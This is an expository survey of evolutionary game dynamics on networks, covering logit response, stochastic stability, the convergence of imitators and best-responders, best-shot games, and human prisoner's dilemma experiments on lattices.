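When β is 0, the player chooses each option with equal probability, and as β grows, logit response approaches best response. The formula resembles the one for pairwise comparison, but it compares two options at the player's own node instead of the player's income with a neighbour's. Blume (1993) introduced the rule to games between neighbours in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*. According to *Dynamics in congestion games* (2017), the rule partly answered the criticism that earlier predictions were extremely sensitive to the assumed pattern of mistakes.

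Suppose a B-player has k neighbours, of whom m play A. Switching to A changes its income by

m(1 − T) + (k − m)S.

We assign each A-A link the value 1 − T, each B-B link the value −S and each mixed link the value 0. The first two values are what a player on the link would lose by deviating alone. The potential, W, is the sum of the values of all links in the network. When the B-player switches, m links change from mixed to A-A, which adds m(1 − T), and the other k − m links change from B-B to mixed, which removes (k − m)(−S). The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the player's own income.

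In the running example (S = −3, T = −1), each A-A link adds 2 to the potential and each B-B link adds 3. If a B-player with two neighbours of each kind switches to A, its income falls from −2 to −4. The potential gains 2 × 2 and loses 2 × 3, so it also falls by 2. The potential does not measure welfare, because it leaves out the switch's effect on the neighbours' incomes. All-B has the higher potential here even though everyone earns less than in all-A.

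The long-run behaviour follows from comparing two states that differ in one player's strategy. When that player revises, the odds of choosing A over B are e^(βΔW), where ΔW is the potential with A minus the potential with B. Moves between the two states balance if the state with A is e^(βΔW) times as common as the state with B. One distribution satisfies this for every such pair of states at once:

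P(state) is proportional to e^(βW).

For just two linked players in the running example, the distribution is as follows.

| β | Both play A | Both play B | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 68% | 7% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 0.02% |

As β grows, a population of any size spends almost all its time in the state with the highest potential. Each link contributes at most the larger of 1 − T and −S to the potential. On a connected network, every link reaches that value only if everyone plays the same strategy. All-A is therefore stochastically stable when 1 − T > −S, that is, when T < S + 1, and all-B is when T > S + 1. The outcome depends only on which strategy is risk-dominant, and not on the degree, the clustering or the arrangement of the links.

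### Who revises, and which mistakes they make

The balancing argument needs players to revise one at a time. If several switch together, the change in potential is no longer the sum of the gains each expected. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, allowed any rule for who revises when. They found that logit response can fail to select the state with the highest potential in games without an exact potential. An exact potential is a function that always changes by the switching player's own gain. Even in games that have one, logit response can fail to select that state once several players can revise together.

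Simultaneous revision does not change the long-run outcome in the simplest coordination case, where two linked players in the running example both revise in every round. If one of them leaves all-A by mistake, at a payoff loss of 2, they swap strategies each round until one of them makes another mistake. A mistake by the player facing an A-player has a payoff loss of 2 and produces all-B, while a mistake by the player facing a B-player has a payoff loss of 3 and produces all-A. All-B remains the long-run outcome because leaving it for good takes mistakes with a total payoff loss of 6, compared with 4 for leaving all-A.

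Suppose players on a star network make every mistake with the same small probability, as in the models that count mistakes. Both equilibria are then stochastically stable, however safe B is. If the hub switches from B to A by mistake, each outer player's only neighbour now plays A, so they may all follow before the hub revises again. One mistake by the hub is also enough to turn all-A into all-B. In a large well-mixed population with the same mistakes, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable.

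Logit response removes this tie because players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. If everyone plays B in the running example with 20 outer players, the hub loses 60 by switching, while an outer player loses 3. Under uniform mistakes, the hub and the outer players are equally likely to err.

Peski (2010), in *Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics*, studied ½-dominant strategies, which are the unique best reply whenever at least half of one's opponents play them. In a two-strategy game, this is the same as being risk-dominant. Peski extended an earlier result of Ellison's on the selection of such strategies to all networks, and proved that they are the only ones selected on networks that meet a simple condition. Uniqueness needs a condition, as the star network shows. According to Nax and Newton, this work covers myopic players under a general class of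 noisy rules.

### Three strategies

A game with three strategies may have no ½-dominant strategy. Weidenholzer notes that simple local models can then select a different outcome from the well-mixed benchmark. The following game is an example. The entries are payoffs to the player choosing the row.

| | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y | Opponent plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 7 | 0 | 0 |
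| **Y** | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| **Z** | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Z risk-dominates both X and Y in pairwise comparisons. But against an opponent who is equally likely to play X or Z, the best reply is Y, which earns 5.5 while Z earns 4 and X earns 3.5.

In a large well-mixed population with uniform mistakes, 40 per cent of the players must make mistakes to move the population from all-Y to all-Z. Only a third must do so to move it from all-Z to all-Y, if they switch to X, because Y is then the best reply for everyone else. All-X is easier to leave than either, so all-Y is stochastically stable.

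On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, a single Z-player can convert an all-Y population. A player with one Y-neighbour and one Z-neighbour earns 12 from Z and 11 from Y, so Z spreads along the ring. If one player in an all-Z population plays X by mistake, its two neighbours can switch to Y, but Z then spreads back from both sides. At least a quarter of the players must make mistakes to move the population away from all-Z for good. That number grows with the size of the ring, so all-Z is stochastically stable on a large ring. Best-responders on these two networks therefore end up with different conventions, even though their mistakes follow the same rule.

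### Groups that hold out without noise

When players make no mistakes, the outcome depends on the starting point, and the network can determine how far a strategy spreads. In *Contagion* (2000), Stephen Morris analysed this in terms of cohesion, the share of each member's neighbours who belong to the same group. If everyone in a group plays A and more than a share x* of each member's neighbours are also in the group, no member has a reason to switch, whatever outsiders do.

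In the running example x* is 60 per cent. If five players are all linked to each other and each has one neighbour outside the group, 80 per cent of each member's neighbours are inside it. When all five play A and every outsider plays B, each member earns 4 − 3 = 1 with A and would earn −4 with B, so the group keeps playing A forever. A run of A-players on Ellison's ring cannot persist in this way, because the players at its ends have only half their neighbours inside the run.

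Joining 20 such groups of five makes a network of 100 players in which each group can keep its own convention. The network therefore has 2²⁰, or more than a million, states in which no best-responder wants to change, compared with two in a well-mixed population of the same size.

These groups also limit a result in the sequel to Blume's 1993 paper. Blume showed there that in large populations with small neighbourhoods, best-responders who revise in random order coordinate on the risk-dominant strategy, even with no lasting noise. This cannot hold from every starting state on every network, because the groups of five never change under any order of revision.

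### Small networks with random starts

Buskens and Snijders (2015), in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, tested how often the network matters to best-responders who start at random. They simulated 112,614 connected networks of 2 to 25 players, in games where B was risk-dominant. In their main analysis, each player began with a 50 per cent chance of playing A. After each round, the player moved that chance ten percentage points towards the strategy that would have been the best reply. A second version with strict best response gave similar results.

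A did worse the riskier it was. Its average final share was about 27 per cent when x* was just above one half, 8 per cent when x* was about 0.6, and below 1 per cent when x* was two thirds or more. The network made a clear difference only at the lower of these values of x*.

The table gives the estimated change in A's final share, in percentage points, when one characteristic rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same.

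| Characteristic | x* between 0.5 and 0.6 | x* from 0.6 to 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
| Density (share of possible links that exist) | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Centralisation (spread of degrees, relative to network size) | +0.9 | about 0 |
| Segmentation (share of unlinked pairs at least three links apart) | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Share of players with an odd degree | +3.0 | +0.6 |

Buskens and Snijders explain why the effect of segmentation changes sign. Divisions in a network stop A from spreading everywhere, but they also protect pockets of A when B is taking over, and this protection matters more as A becomes riskier. Odd degrees help because, as on random networks, players with an odd number of neighbours follow the majority when x* is slightly above one half.

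Buskens and Snijders prove that the network has no effect on A's average share when x* is exactly one half, and that every effect reverses when x* is below one half. Density therefore helps whichever strategy is not risk-dominant, and neither dense nor centralised networks favour efficiency as such.

Chance at the start probably explains much of the effect of density. In a complete network of 25 players, 14 or more start with A about a third of the time, which is enough for the population to settle on A when x* is about 0.55. With 1,000 players, more than 55 per cent almost never start with A. Buskens and Snijders suggest that studies of large networks found no such effects because they averaged over too many payoffs. But Roca and colleagues also compared outcomes game by game and still found hardly any difference when the population started evenly split, so population size is the more likely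 reason.

### Why some networks take so long

With persistent noise, even the most cohesive groups eventually switch, but the population must first pass through states with lower potential. Under logit response, the waiting time is of the order of e^(βD), where D is the largest drop in potential along the route that keeps this drop as small as possible.

Suppose everyone plays A in the running example and a group of players switches to B. The value of each link inside the group rises from 2 to 3, and the value of each link from the group to an outsider falls by 2. The table compares square blocks on a lattice of degree 4 with connected groups on a random network of the same degree, where small groups usually contain no loops.

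| Players in the group | Change in potential, lattice | Change in potential, random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −8 |
| 4 | −12 | −17 |
| 9 | −12 | −32 |
| 16 | −8 | −53 |
| 25 | 0 | −80 |
| 36 | +12 | −113 |

On the lattice, the border of a block of B players grows more slowly than its interior. If players join the block one at a time, the potential never falls by more than 16, and it has recovered fully once the block has more than 25 players, whatever the size of the lattice. On the random network, each new member adds only one link inside the group and raises the number of links to outsiders by two. The potential keeps falling until the group is large enough for loops to become common, and that size grows with the population.

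Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, proved the general version. As noise becomes very small, the drop D stays bounded on networks that link only players close together in a space of fixed dimension, such as rings and lattices. On random regular graphs of degree 3 or more, D grows at least in proportion to the number of players if the risk-dominant strategy's advantage is small enough, so the waiting time grows exponentially with the population. The same holds for networks whose hubs form because newcomers prefer to link to well-connected players.

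On a small-world network, the wait can be short or long, depending on how far the long-range links tend to reach. In Montanari and Saberi's version, each player on a grid of dimension d also has a few long-range links, which reach a player at distance L with probability proportional to L^(−r). If r is below d, long links are common and D grows in proportion to the population, again for a small enough advantage. If r is d or more, they could guarantee only much slower growth. In simulations with 1,000 players on a ring, waiting times rose steeply as r fell towards 1 and below.

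These predictions are the opposite of those for an epidemic, which spreads fastest in networks with many long links and hubs. One infected contact can pass on a disease, but a best-responder usually switches only after several neighbours have, and a long link tends to bring a new strategy to a place where nobody else uses it.

Tight groups can speed up or slow down the switch from A to B. In the network made of groups of five, converting the first group requires a drop of 15, and later groups are easier because some of their outside neighbours already play B. The number of groups hardly matters. With groups of ten, each member again having one outside neighbour, the drop rises to 50. At β = 0.5, the waiting time is of the order of 2,000 revisions with groups of five and 70 billion with groups of ten. A large, densely linked group with few links to the rest of the network can delay the whole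 population, a case that Montanari and Saberi's theorem also covers.

### Fast spread on any network

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by keeping the noise at a fixed level. They ask how long the risk-dominant strategy takes to reach a majority when nobody plays it at the start. The answer depends on the error rate, which is the chance that a player tries the new strategy when none of its neighbours uses it, and on the relative gain in potential. When B is the risk-dominant strategy, that gain is

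α = −S/(1 − T) − 1.

If the error rate is at least 5 per cent and α is above 0.83, the expected waiting time has an upper limit that does not depend on the network or its size. If α is at least 1.5, the limit is fewer than 80 revisions per player. Kreindler and Young give the example of a communication technology that is twice as good as the old one. If people review their choice weekly and initially choose the best response nine times out of ten, the new technology takes over in less than seven months on any network.

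Each player's chance of choosing the new strategy depends on the share of its neighbours who use it. In their proof, Kreindler and Young take any overall share of users below one half and calculate the lowest average chance that any distribution of those users among neighbourhoods could produce. If this lowest average exceeds the current share, the share is expected to grow however the players are linked.

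The running example has α = 0.5, so the 5 per cent guarantee does not cover it. At an error rate of 10 per cent, Kreindler and Young's formula gives a limit of about 63 revisions per player. B, the convention that spreads quickly on every network, is the worse equilibrium in this game.

The two sets of results are compatible because they treat noise differently. Montanari and Saberi let mistakes become ever rarer on a given network, so the population must wait for an unlikely series of them. In Kreindler and Young's model, mistakes are common enough that the new strategy gains adopters on average from the start. Which results apply depends on how often people depart from their best response. Kreindler and Young also point out that the network still matters below their limit, since the new strategy spreads much faster on some networks than in the worst case.

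On networks with unequal degrees, their measure gives more weight to players with more links, so on a star the new strategy has a "majority" as soon as the hub adopts it. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) proved a limit for the unweighted share of players that holds on any network, even if links run in only one direction or change over time.

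The network also affects whether the new strategy lasts. Arieli and colleagues showed that on large regular networks, under the conditions for fast spread and at a fixed level of noise, the expected time before a well-established strategy loses much of its share grows exponentially with the population. On a star, that time stays bounded however many players there are, because the hub sometimes switches back by mistake and most of the outer players then follow it.

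### Copying and logit choice across space

In *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games*, Hwang, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2010) put imitation and logit choice into the same spatial model. Their players are spread continuously over a line or a plane, and each interacts with many others, more strongly with those nearby. When the number of players is very large, random fluctuations average out and an equation describes how the share of players choosing A changes at each location.

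In one game, two A-players earn twice as much as two B-players, and mixed pairs earn nothing. Normalised, it has S = −1 and T = −1, so x* is one third and A is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. At the start, one stretch of a ring, containing a sixth of the population, played A and everyone else played B. A well-mixed population with the same starting share goes to all-B, since a sixth is below one third. In the spatial model, logit players typically reached all-A. A player at the edge of the stretch has A-players on one side and B-players on the other, so it meets A half the time, which is above one third and makes A the better choice.

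Imitators who started from the same stretch of A-players kept both strategies in use for a very long time. The contrast was similar when the initial share of A varied in gentle waves around one half. Logit players soon coordinated on A everywhere, but imitators separated into lasting regions of A and B. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the borders between regions explain the difference. The borders are sharp under imitation, whereas logit players near a border sometimes choose the worse strategy, which blurs the border and lets it move faster.

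Unlike the imitation rules described so far, the rule in this model ignores what other players earn. A player picks a nearby player's strategy and adopts it at a rate proportional to what it would gain from that strategy at its own location. Its neighbours' neighbours therefore have no direct influence on its decision, so the lasting regions cannot come from players being misled by a neighbour's success that depends on players two links away. The regions last because players can adopt only a strategy in use nearby and respond weakly when the gain is small.

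Logit players did not always coordinate either. When the two equilibria were equally good, neither strategy had an advantage at a border, so patterns could persist under both rules. In the unequal games, the imitators' patterns delayed coordination on A, which was both safer (risk dominant) and better (payoff dominant).

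## Whether play settles: networks of imitators and networks of best responders

A population selects an equilibrium only if its players eventually stop changing strategy. A state is a rest point if no player would switch when given the chance to revise, and a Nash equilibrium if no player would earn more by switching alone. Under best response the two are the same, since players switch only when they gain. Under imitation, a state can be one without being the other. For example, snowdrift is an anti-coordination game, meaning that each strategy is the better reply to the other, so any player at all-B would gain by switching to A. Imitators stay at all-B anyway because they have no A-player to copy.

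### Why best-responders stop

If everyone plays the same game and players revise one at a time, best-responders who make no mistakes eventually stop switching. They switch only if they gain, and each switch raises the potential W, introduced with logit response, by exactly the switching player's gain. Play therefore never returns to an earlier state, and a finite network has only finitely many states. In the running example (S = −3, T = −1), each switch raises W by at least 1, and W lies between 0 and 3 times the number of links. A network of 1,000 players with four neighbours each has 2,000 links, so play stops after at most 6,000 switches. The same argument works in snowdrift.

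Players may also have different thresholds for how many A-neighbours they need before they prefer A. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, proved that best-responders still reach an equilibrium with probability one on every network and for every distribution of thresholds, provided all players coordinate or all anti-coordinate. The result also holds for some forms of revision in which several players switch together.

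When players revise one at a time, a modified potential explains the result. It equals the number of links between A-players minus the sum of the A-players' thresholds, each measured in A-neighbours. Every switch by a coordinating player raises the potential, and every switch by an anti-coordinating player lowers it. If a network contains both kinds of player, the potential can rise and fall forever. This can happen with just two linked players, if one wants to match the other and the other wants to differ. Vanelli, in *On network games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*, also attributes the possible absence of a Nash equilibrium to this mixture, since neither an irregular network nor differences in thresholds can cause it alone.

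### When imitators stop

In *The lower convergence tendency of imitators compared to best responders*, Cao, Riehl and Ramazi (2022) proved a narrower result for players who imitate the best and revise one at a time. These players settle on every network if each player earns more from an opponent who plays the same strategy than from one who plays the other. In normalised form, this requires S < 1 and T < 0.

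Ranking players by income shows why these conditions are enough. When a player switches to A because the highest earner it can see is an A-player, the copied player gains 1 − S, since one of its B-neighbours now plays A. Only the player who switched and its B-neighbours can lose income, and all of them were earning less than the copied player. The switch therefore raises the copied player's income without lowering the income of anyone ranked at or above it.

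If we order such lists like words in a dictionary, by the first entry that differs, the new list ranks above the old one. A switch to B also raises the ranking, because the copied B-player gains −T. Since every switch raises the ranking, play cannot repeat a state and must stop.

*Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* notes that the condition on T excludes some coordination games. The running example satisfies it, but the stag hunt does not, because its T lies between 0 and 1. A B-player in a stag hunt earns less once a neighbour copies it, so the argument fails. Imitators in a stag hunt may still settle, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

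When the condition does hold, outside rewards also have predictable effects. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, considered a population of imitators at rest and an authority that starts rewarding some of them for playing A. Nobody then switches from A to B, because an additional A-player can only raise the payoffs of A-players and lower those of B-players. The population reaches the same new rest point whatever the order of revision, so the authority can find the smallest sufficient uniform reward by simulating one order for each amount it considers.

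### Three imitators who never settle

Three players who are all neighbours play a snowdrift game with S = 0.8 and T = 1.2. They revise their strategies one at a time and make no mistakes.

| State | Each A-player earns | Each B-player earns | Imitate-the-best | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A, two B | 1.6 | 1.2 | a B-player switches to A | a B-player switches to A |
| Two A, one B | 1.8 | 2.4 | an A-player switches to B | nobody switches |

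The imitators alternate between these two states forever. The second state is a Nash equilibrium, but the imitators leave it each time because the lone B-player earns the most and an A-player copies it. This reduces the A-player's income from 1.8 to 1.2 and the B-player's from 2.4 to 1.2. Proportional imitators also alternate forever, but more slowly.

*Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) gives a similar example without imitation. Three players each adopt whichever of two colours is less common in the whole population, themselves included. When two players have red and one has blue, a red player who revises switches to blue, which makes red the rarer colour. If players counted only the other two, the red player would see one of each colour and have no reason to switch.

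Cao and colleagues showed that large classes of networks, not just the triangle, never settle when some imitators do not meet the payoff condition, even if everyone has the same payoffs.

Play can also fluctuate endlessly without a complex network. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) studies well-mixed populations in which players have different payoffs but all copy the highest earner. If everyone has coordination payoffs, or everyone has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, play always settles. This holds even when T is positive, so the stricter condition applies only to networks. Endless fluctuation requires some players with anti-coordination payoffs.

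In one of Fu and Ramazi's examples, 100 players of four payoff types start with 35 playing A. The order in which they revise their choices alone determines whether they settle or the number playing A keeps fluctuating between 37 and 63.

### Imitators and best-responders together

Sakhaei and colleagues proved that networks containing both imitators and best-responders settle with probability one if everyone has coordination payoffs and players revise in random order. The proof relies on players moving towards a strategy only when somebody else has adopted it, which is true of imitators when T is below 0. It does not need a potential function.

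The proof constructs an order of revision that brings any such population to rest. Suppose the first few players are content with their strategies and the next player revises and switches to A. This can only cause players in the first group to switch to A, and each can do so only once, so they soon become content again and the next player can be added. For three players the full order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1. A random order of revision will eventually contain this sequence.

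The result gives no useful estimate of how long settling takes. For ten players the sequence has 295 steps, and the chance that the next 295 random revisions follow it exactly is 1 in 10²⁹⁵. Play may settle much sooner through other sequences of revisions.

The proof also leaves open whether a mixed population could keep changing strategies forever under some order of updates. *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* rules this out for lines, rings, star-like networks and sparse trees. The argument for lines relies on the fact that the number of unbroken runs of players with the same strategy never rises. Imitators cannot start a new run in the middle of an old one, because they have nobody to copy, and best-responders have no reason to. The question is still open for other networks.

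Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, added anti-coordinating players to the mixture. In a finite well-mixed population, the share of A-players may then fluctuate forever. Under mild conditions on the payoffs and the proportions of each type, the fluctuations shrink to zero as the population grows. Large swings like those in Fu and Ramazi's example may therefore be a feature of small populations. This result does not extend to sparse networks, where a player has only a few neighbours however large the population is.

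*Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (2020) covers an intermediate case, in which each node is a large community instead of one player. In potential games, imitation leads to the Nash equilibria under some conditions on the network. According to the paper, there is still no general theory of imitators who revise at different times.

### How many rest points a network has

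Best-responders settle on every network, but the network affects how many rest points they can settle at. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* counts every rest point on networks of 30 players with an average degree of 4. More clustering meant fewer rest points in coordination games and more in anti-coordination games. Coordinating players with many common neighbours tend to end up with the same strategy, whereas anti-coordinating players can divide a cluster between the two strategies in many ways. More unequal degrees meant fewer rest points in both kinds of game, because most players then respond to a few hubs.

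The network also affected how long play took to settle. As the average distance between players rose, coordinating players took longer and anti-coordinating players took less time.

Networks of the same size can have very different numbers of rest points. Suppose ten hubs form a line, and each is also linked to four players who have no other links, or five if the hub is at an end. These players always adopt their hub's strategy, and they make up at least two thirds of its neighbours. That is above the running example's threshold of 60 per cent, so any combination of strategies among the hubs can last. By the formula in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, this network of 52 players has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rest points, whereas a plain line of 52 players has two.

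### When one contributor is enough

In *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games*, Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2015) compared proportional imitation with best response in two games. In the best-shot game, A means contributing to a local good at a cost c between 0 and 1. A contributor always earns 1 − c, while a non-contributor earns 1 if at least one neighbour contributes and 0 otherwise. With two players, this is a snowdrift game.

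The simulations started with half the players contributing and let a tenth of them revise in each round. Proportional imitators always ended at all-B, on both Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks. A contributor next to a non-contributor earns 1 − c and sees a neighbour earning 1, so it may copy that neighbour. The non-contributor never copies in the other direction. In the mean-field approximation, the share x of contributors follows

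dx/dt = −cx(1 − x),

apart from a constant that sets the speed. In the end everyone earns 0, although any player could earn 1 − c by contributing. Imitation thus leads to a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, and the network makes no difference.

Cimini (2017) found in *Evolutionary network games* that imitation can still fail to reach a Nash equilibrium when players make mistakes. If players copy worse-earning neighbours with a probability above c, everyone ends up contributing. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since any player could stop contributing and still receive the benefit.

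Best-responders always reached Nash equilibria in which some players contribute. If a share x of players contributes on an Erdős–Rényi network of average degree k, the chance that none of a player's neighbours contributes is about e^(−kx). Players contribute only when no neighbour does, so x settles near the solution of x = e^(−kx), which is about 30 per cent at degree 4 and 19 per cent at degree 9. With c = 1/2 and 19 per cent contributing, players earn about 0.91 on average, compared with 0.5 if everyone contributes and 0 under imitation.

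Scale-free networks had more contributors than Erdős–Rényi networks with the same number of links. Scale-free networks have more players with few neighbours, and these players are less likely to have a contributor next to them.

### A coordination game with a fixed cost

In the second game, an A-player earns α for each A-neighbour and loses a fixed amount c, while a B-player earns 0. All-B is always a Nash equilibrium. All-A is one only if even the player with the fewest neighbours earns more than 0 in total, so α must exceed c divided by the smallest degree.

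| Network | End state under proportional imitation | End state under best response |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | all-B at low α; all-A at higher α, often not a Nash equilibrium | all-B at low α; a mixture or all-A at higher α; always a Nash equilibrium |
| Scale-free | all-B at low α; then mixtures that are not Nash equilibria; all-A at high α | share of A rises gradually with α; always a Nash equilibrium |

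Suppose c is 0.5, α is 0.2 and everyone plays A. A player with two neighbours earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and would do better with B. A best-responder would switch to B, but an imitator would keep playing A because there is no B-player to copy.

The network also changes how large α must be for A to spread. On Erdős–Rényi networks with average degree k, the mean-field estimate of this threshold for a population that starts evenly split is 2c/k, or about 0.11 when c is 0.5 and k is 9. The simulated threshold was somewhat lower for proportional imitation and approached the estimate as k rose. On scale-free networks, under both rules, the level of α at which some players keep A falls towards zero as the population grows.

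Hubs cause this difference. If α is 0.01 and half of a hub's 1,000 neighbours play A, the hub earns 5 from playing A, or 4.5 after the cost of 0.5. A player with nine neighbours would lose almost the whole cost. A hub that best-responds therefore keeps playing A, and a hub among imitators gives its neighbours a profitable example to copy.

Cimini concludes that networks affect coordination games more than anti-coordination games, whereas a 2007 study by Bramoullé found much stronger effects in anti-coordination games. Cimini's conclusion depends partly on the fixed cost, which a hub incurs only once however many neighbours it has. In Roca and colleagues' simulations, all payoffs come from separate games with each neighbour, so a best-responding hub has no such advantage. Scale-free networks made hardly any difference in those simulations when the two strategies were equally common at the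 start.

Cimini's comparison also mainly concerns the overall share of A-players. In the best-shot game, making degrees more unequal changes that share only moderately, but the network strongly constrains which players contribute.

### Contributors who cannot be neighbours

A state of the best-shot game is a Nash equilibrium if and only if no two contributors are neighbours and every non-contributor has at least one contributing neighbour. If two contributors were neighbours, either could stop and still receive the benefit. Bramoullé and Kranton introduced the public-goods game on which the best-shot game is based.

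Every link can matter in such a game. If a new link joins two contributors, one of them will stop contributing. Any neighbour who relied on that player alone must then start, which may allow others to stop. In a coordination game, by contrast, one more A-neighbour changes a best-responder's decision only if the player was already close to its threshold.

The following table applies the two conditions to 21 players with c = 1/2.

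| Network | Contributors at equilibrium | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1 | 20.5 |
| Ring with one neighbour on each side | 7 to 10 | 17.5 to 16 |
| Star with a hub and 20 outer players | the hub alone, or all 20 outer players | 20.5 or 11 |

Best-responders reach one of these equilibria on each network. Proportional imitators all end up playing B on all three networks, for a total payoff of 0, unless everyone contributes at the start. So in this game the network determines the outcome under best response but has no effect under imitation, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in coordination games.

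On the star, best-responders rarely reach the equilibrium with fewer contributors, in which only the hub contributes. When each player is equally likely to start as a contributor or not, they reach it in about one run in 21. The hub must start as a contributor, and every outer player who also started as one must revise before the hub does. If the hub revises sooner, it sees another contributor and stops, and all the outer players then have to contribute.

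Rare mistakes can also favour the equilibrium with the most contributors. Cimini describes a result by Boncinelli and Pin that best-responders select this equilibrium when contributors are the players most likely to make mistakes. On the star, a single mistake by a contributing hub can lead the outer players to contribute instead. If the 20 outer players are contributing and one stops by mistake, the hub still has 19 contributing neighbours and no reason to start.

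## Experiments with people on networks

Researchers have used experiments on networks to study which update rule people follow and whether the network changes the outcome they reach. Answering one question does not answer the other. People who copy the neighbour with the highest payoff may reach the same outcome on every network if they also make many random changes. In a coordination game, the network may affect the outcome even if people never look at others' payoffs.

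In a typical experiment, participants play the same game at computers for dozens of rounds, for real money. Each participant chooses one action per round and plays it against every neighbour. To isolate the effect of the network, researchers often compare groups whose members keep the same neighbours with groups whose members change positions every round. Shuffling positions leaves everyone with the same number of partners but prevents lasting clusters.

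### Fixed and shuffled neighbours in the prisoner's dilemma

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, recruited 400 students and divided them into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma on a four-by-four lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in the other ten had new ones every round. Cooperation started at 70.0 per cent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent with changing ones, then declined in both conditions. The two conditions did not differ significantly, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

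A lattice of 16 players leaves little room for clusters. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 volunteers on a 13-by-13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. They chose payoffs (S = 0, T = 1.43) close to those in Nowak and May's simulations. The same people played 47 rounds on a fixed lattice, 60 rounds with shuffled positions and 58 rounds on a second fixed lattice.

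Cooperation began above 50 per cent on the first lattice and levelled off at a low value after about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20 per cent while neighbours were shuffled, then started at 32 per cent on the second lattice and fell back to about 20 per cent. In simulations of imitate-the-best with the same lattice and payoffs, cooperation either died out or became almost universal. Because a single group played all three parts in sequence, the effects of shuffling and experience are hard to separate. Still, fixed neighbours did not sustain much cooperation before or after the shuffling.

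In 2012, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a large experiment with high-school students on a lattice and on a network where some had more neighbours than others. Students cooperated equally often on both, although simulated imitators usually behave differently on networks with hubs. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020), Grujić and Lenaerts put cooperation in this and similar experiments at around 20 to 30 per cent.

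### How much of this is imitation?

In Traulsen and colleagues' fixed groups, 62 per cent of early choices matched imitate-the-best, but some of these matches may have been chance. With only two actions available, a player who chooses at random matches the rule half the time. Random choice could therefore explain the 38 per cent of choices that broke the rule if players chose at random 76 per cent of the time. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who chose at random this often and otherwise copied their best neighbour. The simulations reproduced the decline in cooperation, and the results were almost indistinguishable whether neighbours were fixed or shuffled.

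The share of choices that broke the imitation rule fell by about 4 per cent per round, to roughly 15 per cent by the end. This does not necessarily mean that players became better imitators, because a defector whose neighbours all defect follows the rule by continuing to defect, and this situation becomes more common as cooperation declines.

Players sometimes switched strategy when all four of their neighbours were using the same strategy as they were, which cannot be imitation. In this situation, defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time and cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, though the second figure is based on only 45 cases. Such spontaneous changes break up clusters of cooperators from the inside, and theoretical models usually assume far fewer of them.

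Grujić and colleagues tested for imitation more strictly. More than 70 per cent of choices on their fixed lattices matched imitate-the-best. They then randomly reassigned people's positions on the lattice a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of choices. The choices matched the rule about as well with these artificial neighbours, so the match gave no evidence that people had copied their real ones. No participant reported copying their best neighbour either.

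A player's last action and the number of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round together predicted the player's next choice. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. The figures below come from straight lines fitted to their data.

| Share of neighbours who cooperated | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | Chance of cooperating after defecting |
|---|---|---|
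| None | 38% | 15% |
| Half | 69% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 5% |

Differences between people could produce part of this pattern, since someone who has just cooperated is more likely to be a cooperative person. Grujić and colleagues therefore excluded players who cooperated or defected more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did. Nearly all the excluded players were defectors. The pattern remained among the others, 125 of the 169 players on the first lattice and 91 on the second.

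### Why ignoring payoffs removes the network effect

A cluster of cooperators grows under imitation because its members earn more and their neighbours copy them, so its growth depends on players responding to earnings. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, worked out what happens when players follow the moody rule, which ignores earnings.

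Suppose everyone follows it and a share x of players cooperate in one round. If the same share holds in each player's neighbourhood, the share in the next round is

(0.38 + 0.62x)x + (0.15 − 0.10x)(1 − x).

The first part of the formula covers players who have just cooperated, and the second covers those who have just defected. The formula does not include the degree or players' incomes. Under it, cooperation falls from 59 per cent to 48, 38, 30 and 25 per cent over the next four rounds and settles at 21 per cent, close to the level in the experiment.

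The network could still matter if cooperators clustered, because the share of cooperators in their neighbourhoods would then be higher than in the population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues checked this by simulating 10,000 players, including some who mostly cooperated and some who mostly defected. A lattice, an Erdős–Rényi network and a scale-free network all gave practically the same level of cooperation as the well-mixed calculation. The network did affect the distribution of earnings and, slightly, how cooperation approached its final level.

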